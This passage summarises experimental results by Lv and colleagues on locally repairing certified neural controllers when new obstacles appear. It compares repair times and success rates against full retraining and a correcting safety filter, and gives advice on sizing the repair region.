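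Local repair succeeded every time in tests on four small control problems with five new obstacles each. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and in the detailed results, most later ones took 11 to 86 seconds. Retraining everything usually failed to finish within two hours. In the only three cases where it did finish, local repair was about 3.5 to 26 times faster, with an average of 17.3. After five repairs, the controllers' performance scores had fallen by an average of 16.2%.

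The alternative to local repair is a filter that corrects the controller every time the system approaches the obstacle. Over 200 runs of one problem with three new obstacles, the filter took 573 seconds of computing and succeeded in 97% of runs, while local repair took 96 seconds and succeeded in all of them. Lv and colleagues consider such filters better suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

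On two of the problems, a box 40% smaller than the standard one made repair impossible, while one 40% larger forced the program to retrain inside it. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle. The machine also needs a safe way to wait until the repair is complete, because the old certificate does not cover the new obstacle.
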